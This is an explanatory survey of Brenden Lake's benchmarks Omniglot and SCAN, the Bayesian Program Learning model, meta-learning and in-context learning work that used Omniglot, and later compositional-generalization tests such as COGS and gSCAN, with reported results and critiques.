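# Brenden Lake's influence on research into compositional generalization and few-shot learning

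## What did Omniglot and SCAN ask machines to do?

Brenden Lake is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University who compares how people and machines learn from small amounts of data. He studied symbolic systems at Stanford, earned a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT in 2014, and worked at New York University until 2025, according to CCN's *Keynote Lecture* (2026), a speaker biography from a computational neuroscience conference. Machine learning researchers know him mostly for two tests he built with co-authors. In Omniglot (2015), a learner sees a new written character once. In SCAN (2018), a learner must follow new combinations of familiar words. His later work on meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC (2023), trains ordinary neural networks to combine words systematically.

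All of this work addresses why people need so much less data than neural networks do. Lake called this difference an "enormous data gap" in the abstract of a 2024 talk for Princeton University's *CSML/CS/PSY Seminar*. On his university page, *Brenden M. Lake*, he argues that if people can do something that current models cannot, then psychologists do not yet fully understand how people do it, and engineers have a problem that they might solve by copying the human solution.

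Omniglot mainly tests *few-shot learning*, which means learning a new category or rule from a handful of examples, or from a single example in *one-shot learning*. SCAN mainly tests *compositional generalization*, which means correctly understanding or producing new combinations of known parts. *Meta-learning* trains a model on many small learning tasks, called *episodes*, so that it learns new tasks of the same kind quickly. Each episode contains some study examples and some queries to answer from them. A *split* is the rule that divides a dataset into training items and test items. The split determines what kind of generalization a test measures, and SCAN's results depend almost entirely on it.

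### Omniglot

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced Omniglot in 2015 in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some of the alphabets belong to living or historic languages, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and others are invented, including one from the television series *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character online with a mouse or trackpad, and each image comes with a record of the path and timing of every stroke.

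Omniglot was unusual for its time because it had many categories but only 20 examples of each. ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition, had fewer categories (1,000) but about 1,200 examples of each. Handwriting also suited a comparison with people, because an unfamiliar alphabet is new to human participants too, and its letters are simple enough that a machine might plausibly capture most of what a person sees in them.

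The authors set aside 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, as background from which a model could learn what characters are generally like. They tested on the other 20. There were five tasks:

- classify: given one image of a new character, find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet;
- parse: work out the strokes that make up a character, and their order and direction;
- draw a new example of a character after seeing it once;
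- invent a new character that fits an alphabet, given a few of its letters;
- invent a new character with no alphabet as a guide.

*The Omniglot challenge*, a later review by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), stressed that a single model was supposed to do all five tasks. Most researchers who used the dataset for meta-learning worked on the first task.

### How Bayesian Program Learning draws and recognises a character

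The 2015 paper presented Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that represents a character as a small probabilistic program for drawing it. The program's upper level describes the character in general (any letter "A"), and its lower level describes a particular drawing of it.

To generate a character, BPL first samples a number of strokes, based on how often each number occurs in the background alphabets. A stroke runs from pressing the pen down to lifting it, and consists of one or more pieces, which are movements separated by brief pauses. BPL samples the number of pieces in each stroke, then selects them one after another from a library of common pen movements, extracted from about 55,000 recorded movements. Each selection depends on the piece before it, so right angles and repeated shapes can appear as often as they do in real scripts. Last, BPL samples where each stroke begins, which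 can be at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independent of the others.

That fixes the character. To produce one drawing, BPL adds small random variations to the shape and size of the pieces, shifts and rescales the whole, and lays simulated ink along the path. Write ψ for the character, θ for the details of one drawing and *I* for the resulting image. The probability of all three together is then

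P(ψ, θ, *I*) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(*I* | θ).

The first factor measures how plausible the character is, the second how plausible this drawing is as a drawing of that character, and the third how well the ink accounts for the pixels.

To recognize a character, the algorithm runs the process backwards. Given one image, it thins the lines to a skeleton one pixel wide and traces the skeleton with a simulated pen on many random walks, which tend to go straight at junctions. Each walk is a guess at how someone might have drawn the character. The algorithm scores the guesses by the probabilities above, fine-tunes the best and keeps five. To compare the image with a second one, it adjusts only the details of these five programs that vary from one drawing to the next, then computes how probable the second image is. It repeats this for each of the 20 candidates and chooses the one with the highest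 score. In practice, Lake and his coauthors fitted the images to each other in both directions because this had worked better in pilot runs.

### The 2015 results

On one-shot classification, the error rates were as follows.

| Learner | Error rate, 20 choices |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |
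| Guessing | 95% |

The convolutional network, a standard design for images, first learned to tell the 964 background characters apart. The researchers then used its internal features to measure how similar two new images were. The Siamese network, which Salakhutdinov had built with two other researchers, learned directly to judge whether two images showed the same character. The hierarchical deep model was a probabilistic network designed to learn from few examples.

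The 40 participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well, so Lake and colleagues treat 4.5% as an upper bound on human error, and the top two rows don't show that a machine beat people. BPL learned from recorded strokes as well as images, while the networks learned from images alone. BPL's designers had also built in the fact that characters come from a moving pen. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of BPL's advantage over the networks came from the kind of model and how much from the extra information.

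Two further experiments suggest that the built-in structure mattered. When Lake and colleagues replaced BPL's strokes and pieces with one long curve per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as the convolutional network's. They also cut the background set from 30 alphabets to five, which is closer to the number a person typically knows. BPL did almost as well (4.3% and 4.0% errors on two different sets of five), but the convolutional network's error rate rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

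For the other tasks, Lake and his coauthors used what they called visual Turing tests. A judge saw nine human drawings of a character next to nine by BPL and had to pick out the machine's. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would be right 50% of the time. They averaged 52%, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. The drawings were matched in size and line style, so judges had to go by the shapes. In the test of parsing, judges watched films of the characters being drawn and were right 59% of the time.

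When people and the machine invented characters for a given alphabet, judges correctly identified the machine's characters 49% of the time on average. But the judges differed widely. Of the 35, 8 could reliably spot the machine's characters, and 10 reliably mistook the people's characters for the machine's. When no alphabet was given, judges were right 51% of the time about a version of BPL that reused parts of background characters.

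BPL still captured less than people do. It did not explicitly represent parallel lines, symmetry, or optional parts such as the bar some people put through a 7.

### The systematicity argument

SCAN grew out of an older dispute about language and thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. They pointed out that native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that native speakers build both sentences from the same parts using the same rule. Since thoughts show the same pattern, they argued, thoughts must have parts and rules as well.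 Connectionist models did not operate on structured expressions, so their design did not explain why people who have one ability also have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a brain might use a network to *implement* a system of symbols, but then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain runs that system.

### SCAN

Nearly thirty years later, Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) tested the argument on the networks that had come to dominate machine translation. It used SCAN, a tiny artificial language with 13 words, 6 possible actions and 20,910 commands. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions.

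Take "jump twice and walk left". The rule for "and" is to carry out the left half and then the right half, so the command divides into "jump twice" and "walk left". "Jump" means JUMP, and "twice" repeats whatever it applies to, which gives JUMP JUMP. "Walk left" means turning left and then walking, or LTURN WALK. The full answer is

JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK.

Replacing "and" with "after" reverses the order of the two halves, giving LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. The same rules apply to "walk", "run", "look" and "jump", so a learner who knows the rules needs only the meaning of a new verb to follow every command that contains it.

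Lake and Baroni gave this task to sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another. In each model, one recurrent network read the command word by word, and a second produced the actions one at a time. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step, carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, running each five times. Every run started from random weights and learned only from SCAN commands.

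They then divided the commands in different ways.

| Split | Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands needing up to 22 actions | commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| New verb: "turn left" | "turn left" by itself, plus all commands with other verbs | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb: "jump" | "jump" by itself, plus all commands with other verbs | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

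The networks did very well on the random split when trained on 80% of the commands, and they already reached about 93% accuracy with 4%. But a random split leaves little that is truly new in the test set. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without an "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, eight times on average. A network could therefore get most test commands right by joining familiar chunks.

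The length split removes some of that help. The training data included every word and modifier, but never in a combination that required so many actions. The networks got only a few commands right, and those were the ones most like the training items. Part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. That is still a large failure, although they concede that people might not cope with very long sequences either.

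SCAN became known for its "jump" result. After learning "jump", "run" and "run twice", networks almost never produced the right actions for "jump twice". Networks of the same kind, on the same 20,910 commands, scored 99.8% on new commands when the training and test sets were split at random. A network that had learned the rule "do *x* twice means do *x*, then *x*" would pass both tests. The high score on the random split therefore could not have been evidence of the rule, and anyone who had looked only at that split would have wrongly concluded that the networks had learned the language.

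The networks did much better on "turn left" than on "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so they had practiced producing it in different contexts. In training, JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The network's internal representations reflected this difference. Its representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while its representation of "jump" was far from those of all other commands.

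Even the success with "turn left" was odd. One network answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a gap that is hard to imagine in a person.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that statistical learning assumes training and test items come from the same distribution, so a network's failure when they differ is no surprise. They reply that the training data contained enough evidence for the rules, and that the two sets would look much alike to a learner working with rules. They also tested whether the network failed because it had no way of knowing that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. So the networks could learn the verb, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a rule would have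 taken effect at once.

The SCAN study offers less evidence about human performance than the Omniglot work did. No people took the SCAN test in this study, and the authors say only that they "suspect" people would have no trouble with "jump", which is reasonable but untested. Their evidence that the problem extends beyond SCAN is also limited. They trained a network to translate short English sentences into French, with the invented sentence "I am daxy" repeated 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", compared with all eight for "tired", a word that had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

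Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks generalize powerfully when new items resemble old ones but lack the ability to extract systematic rules from data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a later study of how networks generalize, summarizes their conclusion more bluntly: after all these years, such networks are still not systematic. Lake and Baroni's evidence covers only recurrent networks trained from scratch on one small language, not other designs or models first trained on large amounts of text. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) soon reported a recurrent design that did substantially better than their near-zero score on the "jump" test.

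Lake and Baroni suggested building more structure into the network, such as separate functions for words like "twice". They also suggested training a network on many small environments with similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the environments share, an idea they later pursued in MLC. They warned that special tricks, such as a mechanism for copying words, might solve SCAN but do little for anything else.

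## How did meta-learning research use Omniglot?

Training a network on many small tasks was an old idea when Lake and Baroni suggested it for SCAN. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) traces meta-learning back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. By 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had trained recurrent networks that could learn an unfamiliar quadratic function from a few points. Computer vision researchers had also worked on one-shot recognition before Omniglot.

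Lake and his co-authors supplied a dataset that suited this research, because meta-learning requires many different small tasks. MNIST, the older standard set of handwritten digits, has only ten categories, which make 252 different groups of five. A set of 1,200 Omniglot characters makes about 20 trillion.

### One episode

In each episode, a network receives one drawing of each of five characters it never saw in training, labelled 1 to 5. It must then label a query, which is another person's drawing of one of the five. Random guessing is right 20% of the time, or 5% of the time with 20 characters. Each label refers to a different character in the next episode, so the network gains nothing by memorizing which character it stood for.

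The task is harder than it looks, because two people's drawings of the same character rarely overlap well. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tried choosing the labelled drawing whose pixels best matched the query's, which gave 41.7% accuracy with five characters to choose from and 26.7% with 20.

### Four methods

In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) gave a network an external memory, a table of numbers it could write to and read from. The network saw Omniglot drawings one at a time, and the correct label for each came only with the next drawing. So it had to store a representation of each drawing, attach the label when it came, and find that entry again when a similar drawing appeared.

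After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on new characters, five per episode. It was 82.8% accurate at a character's second appearance and 98.1% at its tenth, while people scored 57.3% and 92.4%. The human participants could not take notes or look back at earlier drawings, so the comparison measures memory for arbitrary labels as much as skill at recognizing characters.

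Vinyals and colleagues' matching networks take in all the labelled drawings together. A convolutional network turns each drawing into a list of 64 numbers, called its embedding. The method measures how similar the query's embedding is to that of each labelled drawing and converts the similarities into weights that add up to one. Each label's score is the total weight of the drawings with that label. Training uses episodes built like those in the test and adjusts the embeddings to raise the correct label's score. The trained network can then classify new characters without any change to its parameters.

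Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified this. If there are several examples of a character, their method averages the embeddings into a single prototype. It then compares the query with each prototype. If *d*ₖ is the squared distance from the query to prototype *k*, the probability of character *k* is

P(*k*) = exp(−*d*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ).

If the squared distances to the five prototypes are 5, 4, 1, 6 and 9, character 3 is the nearest and gets a probability of about 93%. When each character has only one example, its prototype is that example, and the method differs from matching networks only in its measure of distance.

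Finn and colleagues' method, known as MAML, does change the weights during an episode. It looks for starting weights, θ, from which a little ordinary training goes a long way. Given the five labelled drawings, the network takes a small step that reduces its error on them:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the error, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The network then classifies the queries with the new weights θ′. During meta-training, the algorithm uses the error on those queries to improve the original θ, so that the same kind of step works better in later episodes. Any model that learns by gradient descent can use this procedure. Finn and colleagues also applied it to curve fitting and to simulated running robots.

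| Method | 5 characters | 20 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 5% |
| Memory-augmented network, second appearance | 82.8% | – |
| Matching network | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| MAML | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Prototypical network | 98.8% | 96.0% |

The memory-augmented network's score is not directly comparable with the rest, because it had the harder task of processing drawings in sequence and had no convolutional layers. Finn and colleagues warn that the other scores may not be strictly comparable either, because they could not get the earlier teams' splits of the characters into training and test sets.

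### An easier version of the test

With 20 characters to choose from, MAML and prototypical networks slightly exceed the 95.5% that people scored in Lake's 2015 experiment, but on an easier test. Lake's split uses each alphabet only for training or only for testing, and all 20 choices in a test come from one alphabet. Santoro and colleagues instead trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the other 423. They also counted rotations of each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters. Vinyals and colleagues kept both changes and picked the characters for each episode "independent of alphabet". Snell's and Finn's teams did the same.

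Mixing alphabets removes many of the hardest distinctions. Letters of one script tend to share strokes and proportions, while a Korean letter among 19 from other scripts may stand out by its style alone. The rotations bring the training set to 4,800 characters, about five times Lake's 964. If researchers choose the training characters at random regardless of alphabet, as Finn and colleagues did, most test characters will come from alphabets that also have characters in the training set.

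For their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network under different conditions to measure how much these changes mattered. They did not rerun MAML or the memory-augmented network, so the evidence on the original split covers one of the four methods, plus the closely related matching networks.

| Training characters | Choices in the test | Prototypical network's error |
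|---|---|---|
| 146, from 5 alphabets | same alphabet | 30.1% |
| 964, from 30 alphabets (the original task) | same alphabet | 13.7% |
| 3,856, from 30 alphabets with rotations | same alphabet | 6.0% |
| 4,800, from 40 alphabets with rotations | mixed alphabets | 4.0% |

On the original task, the prototypical network did no better than the plain convolutional network of 2015, which made 13.5% errors without any meta-learning. With five alphabets, it made 30.1% errors against the convolutional network's 23.2%. Most of the improvement came from the rotated characters, which cut the error from 13.7% to 6.0%. Mixing the alphabets, with some further training characters, removed only another two percentage points. Part of the drop attributed to the rotated characters may instead come from the size of the training episodes, since Lake's team used 20 characters per episode on the original task and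 60, more than most alphabets contain, on the expanded one.

Lake and colleagues objected to the rotated characters because most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. Even the original 30 alphabets were more than most people learn. The best neural network on the original task was a recursive cortical network, a design with more built-in structure. Even so, its error rate was 7.3%, compared with 3.3% for BPL.

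### One task out of five

The progress report described less progress on the other four tasks. Networks that drew new examples of a character sometimes varied it too much or too little, and often produced indistinct strokes. Nobody had yet tested their drawings on human judges. Letters that networks invented in the style of a given alphabet tended to be blurry. Networks did better at inventing characters with no alphabet as a guide, and Lake and colleagues thought this task was within reach. No new model had attempted all five tasks.

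Lake and colleagues' main complaint was that researchers had pursued breadth instead of depth. Matching networks, for example, were tested on one task across three datasets instead of five tasks on one dataset. A person who learns a new letter can recognize it, copy it and break it into parts, and Lake and colleagues doubted that a network trained only to distinguish characters could explain this.

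That is a good objection to treating meta-learning as a theory of human concepts, but a weaker one to using it as an engineering method. Finn and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work on photographs and robots as well as letters, so detailed knowledge of how pens move would not have helped them.

### Saturation and successors

Engineers had their own reason to be dissatisfied with Omniglot. In the 20-character test, prototypical networks beat MAML by 0.2 points, less than MAML's margin of error of 0.3. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Meta-Dataset* that scores on Omniglot were so high that comparisons between methods were "mostly uninformative". Kevin Swersky co-wrote both *Meta-Dataset* and the prototypical networks paper.

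Vinyals and colleagues had already introduced a harder alternative, *mini*ImageNet, which has 60,000 small color photographs in 100 categories. Given one example from each of five categories, their best matching network scored 46.6% on *mini*ImageNet, compared with 98.1% on Omniglot. Triantafillou and colleagues thought *mini*ImageNet was reaching its limit too, because recent methods scored about the same when their networks were the same size.

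Meta-Dataset combines ten datasets, including photographs of birds, fungi and traffic signs. The number of categories varies from episode to episode, some categories have more examples than others, and two of the datasets are used only for testing. Omniglot is one of the ten. Triantafillou and colleagues went back to Lake's division of the alphabets and drew each episode from a single alphabet, instead of following the version of the test that most of the field had been using.

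In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) also objected that characters drawn online do not look natural. They offered a generator of printed characters as a harder replacement.

None of this shows that anyone had met the challenge as Lake and colleagues set it. Neural networks did soon reach high accuracy on classification with the original split. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, built a network that compares two drawings part by part. Trained on Lake's 30 alphabets without added rotated characters, it scored 97.5%, and 100% when the program could assume that each query in a set showed a different character. The progress report had described strong built-in assumptions about how characters are made as "so far necessary" for learning from limited background experience, but they were no longer necessary with 30 alphabets. With five alphabets, however,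 the network's accuracy fell to 79%, while BPL's was 95.8%. Adding rotated characters to the training data raised the network's accuracy to 95.1%.

Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, came closer to meeting the demand for a single model that performs all five tasks. Their system is neuro-symbolic, which means it combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Like BPL, it uses a program to draw a character stroke by stroke, but neural networks choose where each stroke starts and what shape it takes, based on what is already on the canvas. This let the model learn how strokes depend on one another, which BPL largely leaves out. The model handled four of the five tasks, and Feinman and Lake left the fifth, inventing letters for a given alphabet, to future work.

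Other researchers continued to work on single tasks. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022) measured whether a network's new examples of a character were both recognizable and as varied as people's, and found models that came close to the human data. This was progress on the fault Lake and colleagues had noticed in 2019. In *The Omniglot Jr. challenge*, Lake also worked with Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues to study whether a model could match children at drawing and classifying characters.

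### Few-shot learning in language models

Since 2020, "few-shot learning" has often referred instead to putting a few solved examples into a language model's input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used the term this way, typically with 10 to 100 examples. The input might contain some English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence to translate. The model's weights do not change. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

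"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, related its use of "few-shot learning" to the earlier one and cited matching networks. It said that in both cases a model learns from a broad range of tasks and then adapts quickly to a new one. But Santoro's and Vinyals's teams had designed their training episodes, while GPT-3 learned only from ordinary text. Omniglot contributed indirectly, because researchers had used it to test the methods from which the language modelers borrowed their terms. GPT-3 itself did not depend on Omniglot. Lake later returned to designed episodes with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

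In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot to study why in-context learning appears in networks that nobody trained for it. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of eight labelled drawings and a query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or use the ones given in the sequence. The test used new characters with newly assigned labels, so a network could succeed only by using the labels in the sequence.

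In-context learning became stronger when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's character appeared three times among the eight drawings. It also became stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Chan and colleagues reached by adding rotated and mirrored copies. Ordinary text similarly contains many rare words that tend to occur in clusters. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same Omniglot data.

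Much of the work with Omniglot in 2025 and 2026 continues this line of research. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied why in-context learning can fade if training goes on long enough. They gave a small transformer two labelled drawings and a query, then swapped the two labels. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Later it gave the label it had memorized, but only when that label was present in the sequence. The two strategies use some of the same parts of the network, which helps explain why in-context learning emerges at all even though it later disappears. In-context learning lasted when the query was the same drawing as one of the examples.

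In such experiments, the characters mainly serve as a large supply of distinct items. Singh and colleagues first passed the drawings through an image network trained on ImageNet, so their transformer did not have to learn what a character looks like. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) used drawings processed the same way to represent seven items in a hierarchy. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), the correct labels change during training and the examples are sometimes wrong. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) used Omniglot for controlled experiments before moving to photographs and textures. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) used Omniglot to test whether a copying mechanism learned on random numbers carries over to images.

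In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which reuse their layers, and grown ones, which add layers by duplicating existing ones. When labels stayed fixed during training, the looped and grown networks kept more of their in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer network and memorized less. When every sequence had new labels, the looped and grown networks learned to use the context sooner, but all the networks were close to 100% by a million training steps.

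## Which benchmarks followed SCAN, and do such artificial tests measure compositional ability?

Lake and Baroni's SCAN has a tiny vocabulary, no environment in which to carry out its commands, and a grammar without recursion, so a phrase can't contain another of the same type, as English clauses can. Over the next few years, Lake and other researchers built tests that removed one or another of these limits.

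Some later benchmarks kept SCAN's language but changed the split or the task. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake left out of training certain combinations of words that the network had otherwise learned well, such as "around" with "right". In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues noticed that a network can choose each SCAN action largely without using the previous actions, which lets overly simple models do well. Their variant, NACS, reverses the task by mapping actions to commands.

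CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) is larger and more realistic than SCAN. The learner turns a question such as "Who directed Elysium?" into a database query. In its hardest splits, each grammatical rule is about as common in training as in testing, but the combinations of rules differ as much as possible.

### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, had networks translate English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that state who did what to whom. For "The baby liked the hedgehog", the correct output is

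\*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄).

There is a baby, a hedgehog and an event of liking, in which the baby likes the hedgehog. The asterisk stands for "the". Each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". Many other nouns occur as objects, so the network only needs to use a known word in a new position. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalization, and it accounts for 18 of their 21 test cases. Other lexical cases involve nouns that occur in training only as isolated words, or verbs that occur only in the active voice.

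The remaining three cases test structural generalization, where the sentence structure is new. In one case, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or prepositional phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, although the training examples go no deeper than two.

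All 21 cases share one training set of 24,155 examples. Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, from scratch. The networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences. The transformer averaged 35% on the generalization set, and the LSTMs averaged 32% and 16%. Nearly all of their correct answers were on the lexical cases, and they scored at or near zero on the structural ones.

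Showing each new word in 100 training examples instead of one helped only with the lexical cases. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. The networks also failed on sentences with three to five levels of nested clauses, which people can follow.

The overall *COGS* score therefore mostly reflects the benchmark's easier part, the lexical cases. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argued that these cases amount to filling slots in fixed templates. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), an extension called SLOG later added 17 structural cases.

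### gSCAN

In SCAN, "walk left" always has the same answer. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, including Baroni and Lake, 2020) introduced gSCAN (grounded SCAN), which puts the commands into a grid world where the answer depends on what else is in the grid. That world contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colors and four sizes.

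Suppose the command is "walk to the small circle". The grid holds a circle of size 2, two cells east and one cell south of the agent, and a larger circle elsewhere. The agent starts facing east, so it should walk, walk, turn right and walk. In training, commands referred to circles of size 2 as "the circle" or "the large circle", but never as "the small circle". A network that has learned "small" as a comparison will reach the correct circle, whereas one that has tied the word to particular sizes will go to the wrong place.

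Ruis and colleagues tested a standard network that combined recurrent and convolutional parts. They also tested it with GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts.

| What is new in the test | Standard network | With GECA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layout of the grid | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| The command calls a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 34.9% |
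| A red square is the target | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| The target lies to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Small" refers to a circle of size 2 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| The agent must push a heavy square it has only pulled | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| "Cautiously", after one training example | 0% | 0% |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7% | 11.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 2.1% | – |

The 35% for "small" overstates the network's ability. When the command also named the color, the standard network was right 53% of the time, but the grid always held two circles of that color, so it was apparently picking one of them at random. With targets to the south-west, the network usually attended to the correct cell but could not produce the unfamiliar pattern of actions needed to reach it. It walked all the way west, or all the way south, and never made the turn.

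### Narrow solutions

GECA scored 87% on SCAN's "jump" split, but on gSCAN it clearly helped only with red squares. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the methods developed for SCAN largely exploited that benchmark's peculiarities.

One such method is CGPS, which Li, Zhao and colleagues presented in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019). CGPS gives each word two representations. One depends on the surrounding command and determines which word the network attends to at each step. The other depends only on the word itself and determines which action the network outputs. This lets "jump" replace "walk" without changing how the network handles the rest of the command. Li and colleagues addressed new verbs but not longer commands.

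In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) checked whether the benefit carried over to CFQ. They also tested T5, a family of transformers that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text.

| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, length | CFQ, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
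| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| T5-base | 99.5% | 14.4% | 31.2% |
| T5-11B, the largest | 98.3% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

CGPS nearly solved the "jump" split but did worse on CFQ than networks with no special design. The comparison is slightly unfair to CGPS, which assumes that every piece of the output corresponds to a word in the input. Database queries break that assumption, so Furrer and colleagues had to work around it. But CGPS also scored only 2.0% on a SCAN split made by CFQ's method, where the assumption holds, compared with 6.1% for the LSTM.

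*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) repeated the same complaint, observing that methods with near-perfect scores need either extra data or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reported 99.6% on SCAN for a model trained on random grammars, but the model also needs a specification of the grammar to use.

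gSCAN had a somewhat different problem. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, did well on most of its splits with a general-purpose transformer, better than specialized methods had done. That would be good news if the splits required compositional understanding. Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, argued that they do not, because a model can ignore many details of the commands and still succeed.

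This is a strong objection to treating a high score on one benchmark as evidence of a general ability, but not much of one to controlled tests themselves, since Furrer and colleagues used another controlled test to expose the weakness of CGPS. It also does not explain away the failures of ordinary networks.

### Small changes in design

An experiment by Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, makes those failures look less damning. SCAN trains a network on longer commands with only three other verbs before testing it on longer commands with "jump". Patel and colleagues added more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same rules. They did not enlarge the training set or change the test, and "jump" still appeared in training only by itself. With enough verbs, standard transformers and LSTMs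 scored nearly perfectly.

The networks still struggled when most of the extra verbs appeared in only one or a few commands. As the number of verbs grew, the network's representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, a closeness that Lake and Baroni had found missing. Furrer and colleagues suspected that pretraining helps on this split for a similar reason, by placing similar words near each other.

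Patel and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse on COGS, which has 80 verbs and 60 nouns in full use. Accuracy fell as they removed these words from training.

This weakens Lake and Baroni's conclusion but does not overturn it. The networks still needed many more verbs than SCAN's three, and Patel and colleagues grant that networks designed for the task have a stronger tendency to generalize. In an earlier experiment by Lake, Linzen and Baroni, people managed a similar task with three known words and 14 examples. But those people had used language all their lives, and three verbs are a very poor sample of any human language.

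COGS turned out to be sensitive to something even less relevant, the notation of its answers. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, changed the notation and some training examples without changing what the sentences mean:

- In COGS, a network writes x₃ as three separate symbols: "x", an underscore and "3". Dropping the first two raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on names that it had met only in isolation and now had to use as objects.
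- Deeply nested sentences are also long, so their answers contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which added length and higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Most of the failure on nested clauses disappeared.
- For phrases that modify subjects, they moved some objects to the front of training sentences ("The box in the tent Emma lent"). Accuracy rose from zero to 8% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it to 55% and 25%, but these sentences also show the network that subjects can have modifiers, which is part of what the test was meant to withhold.

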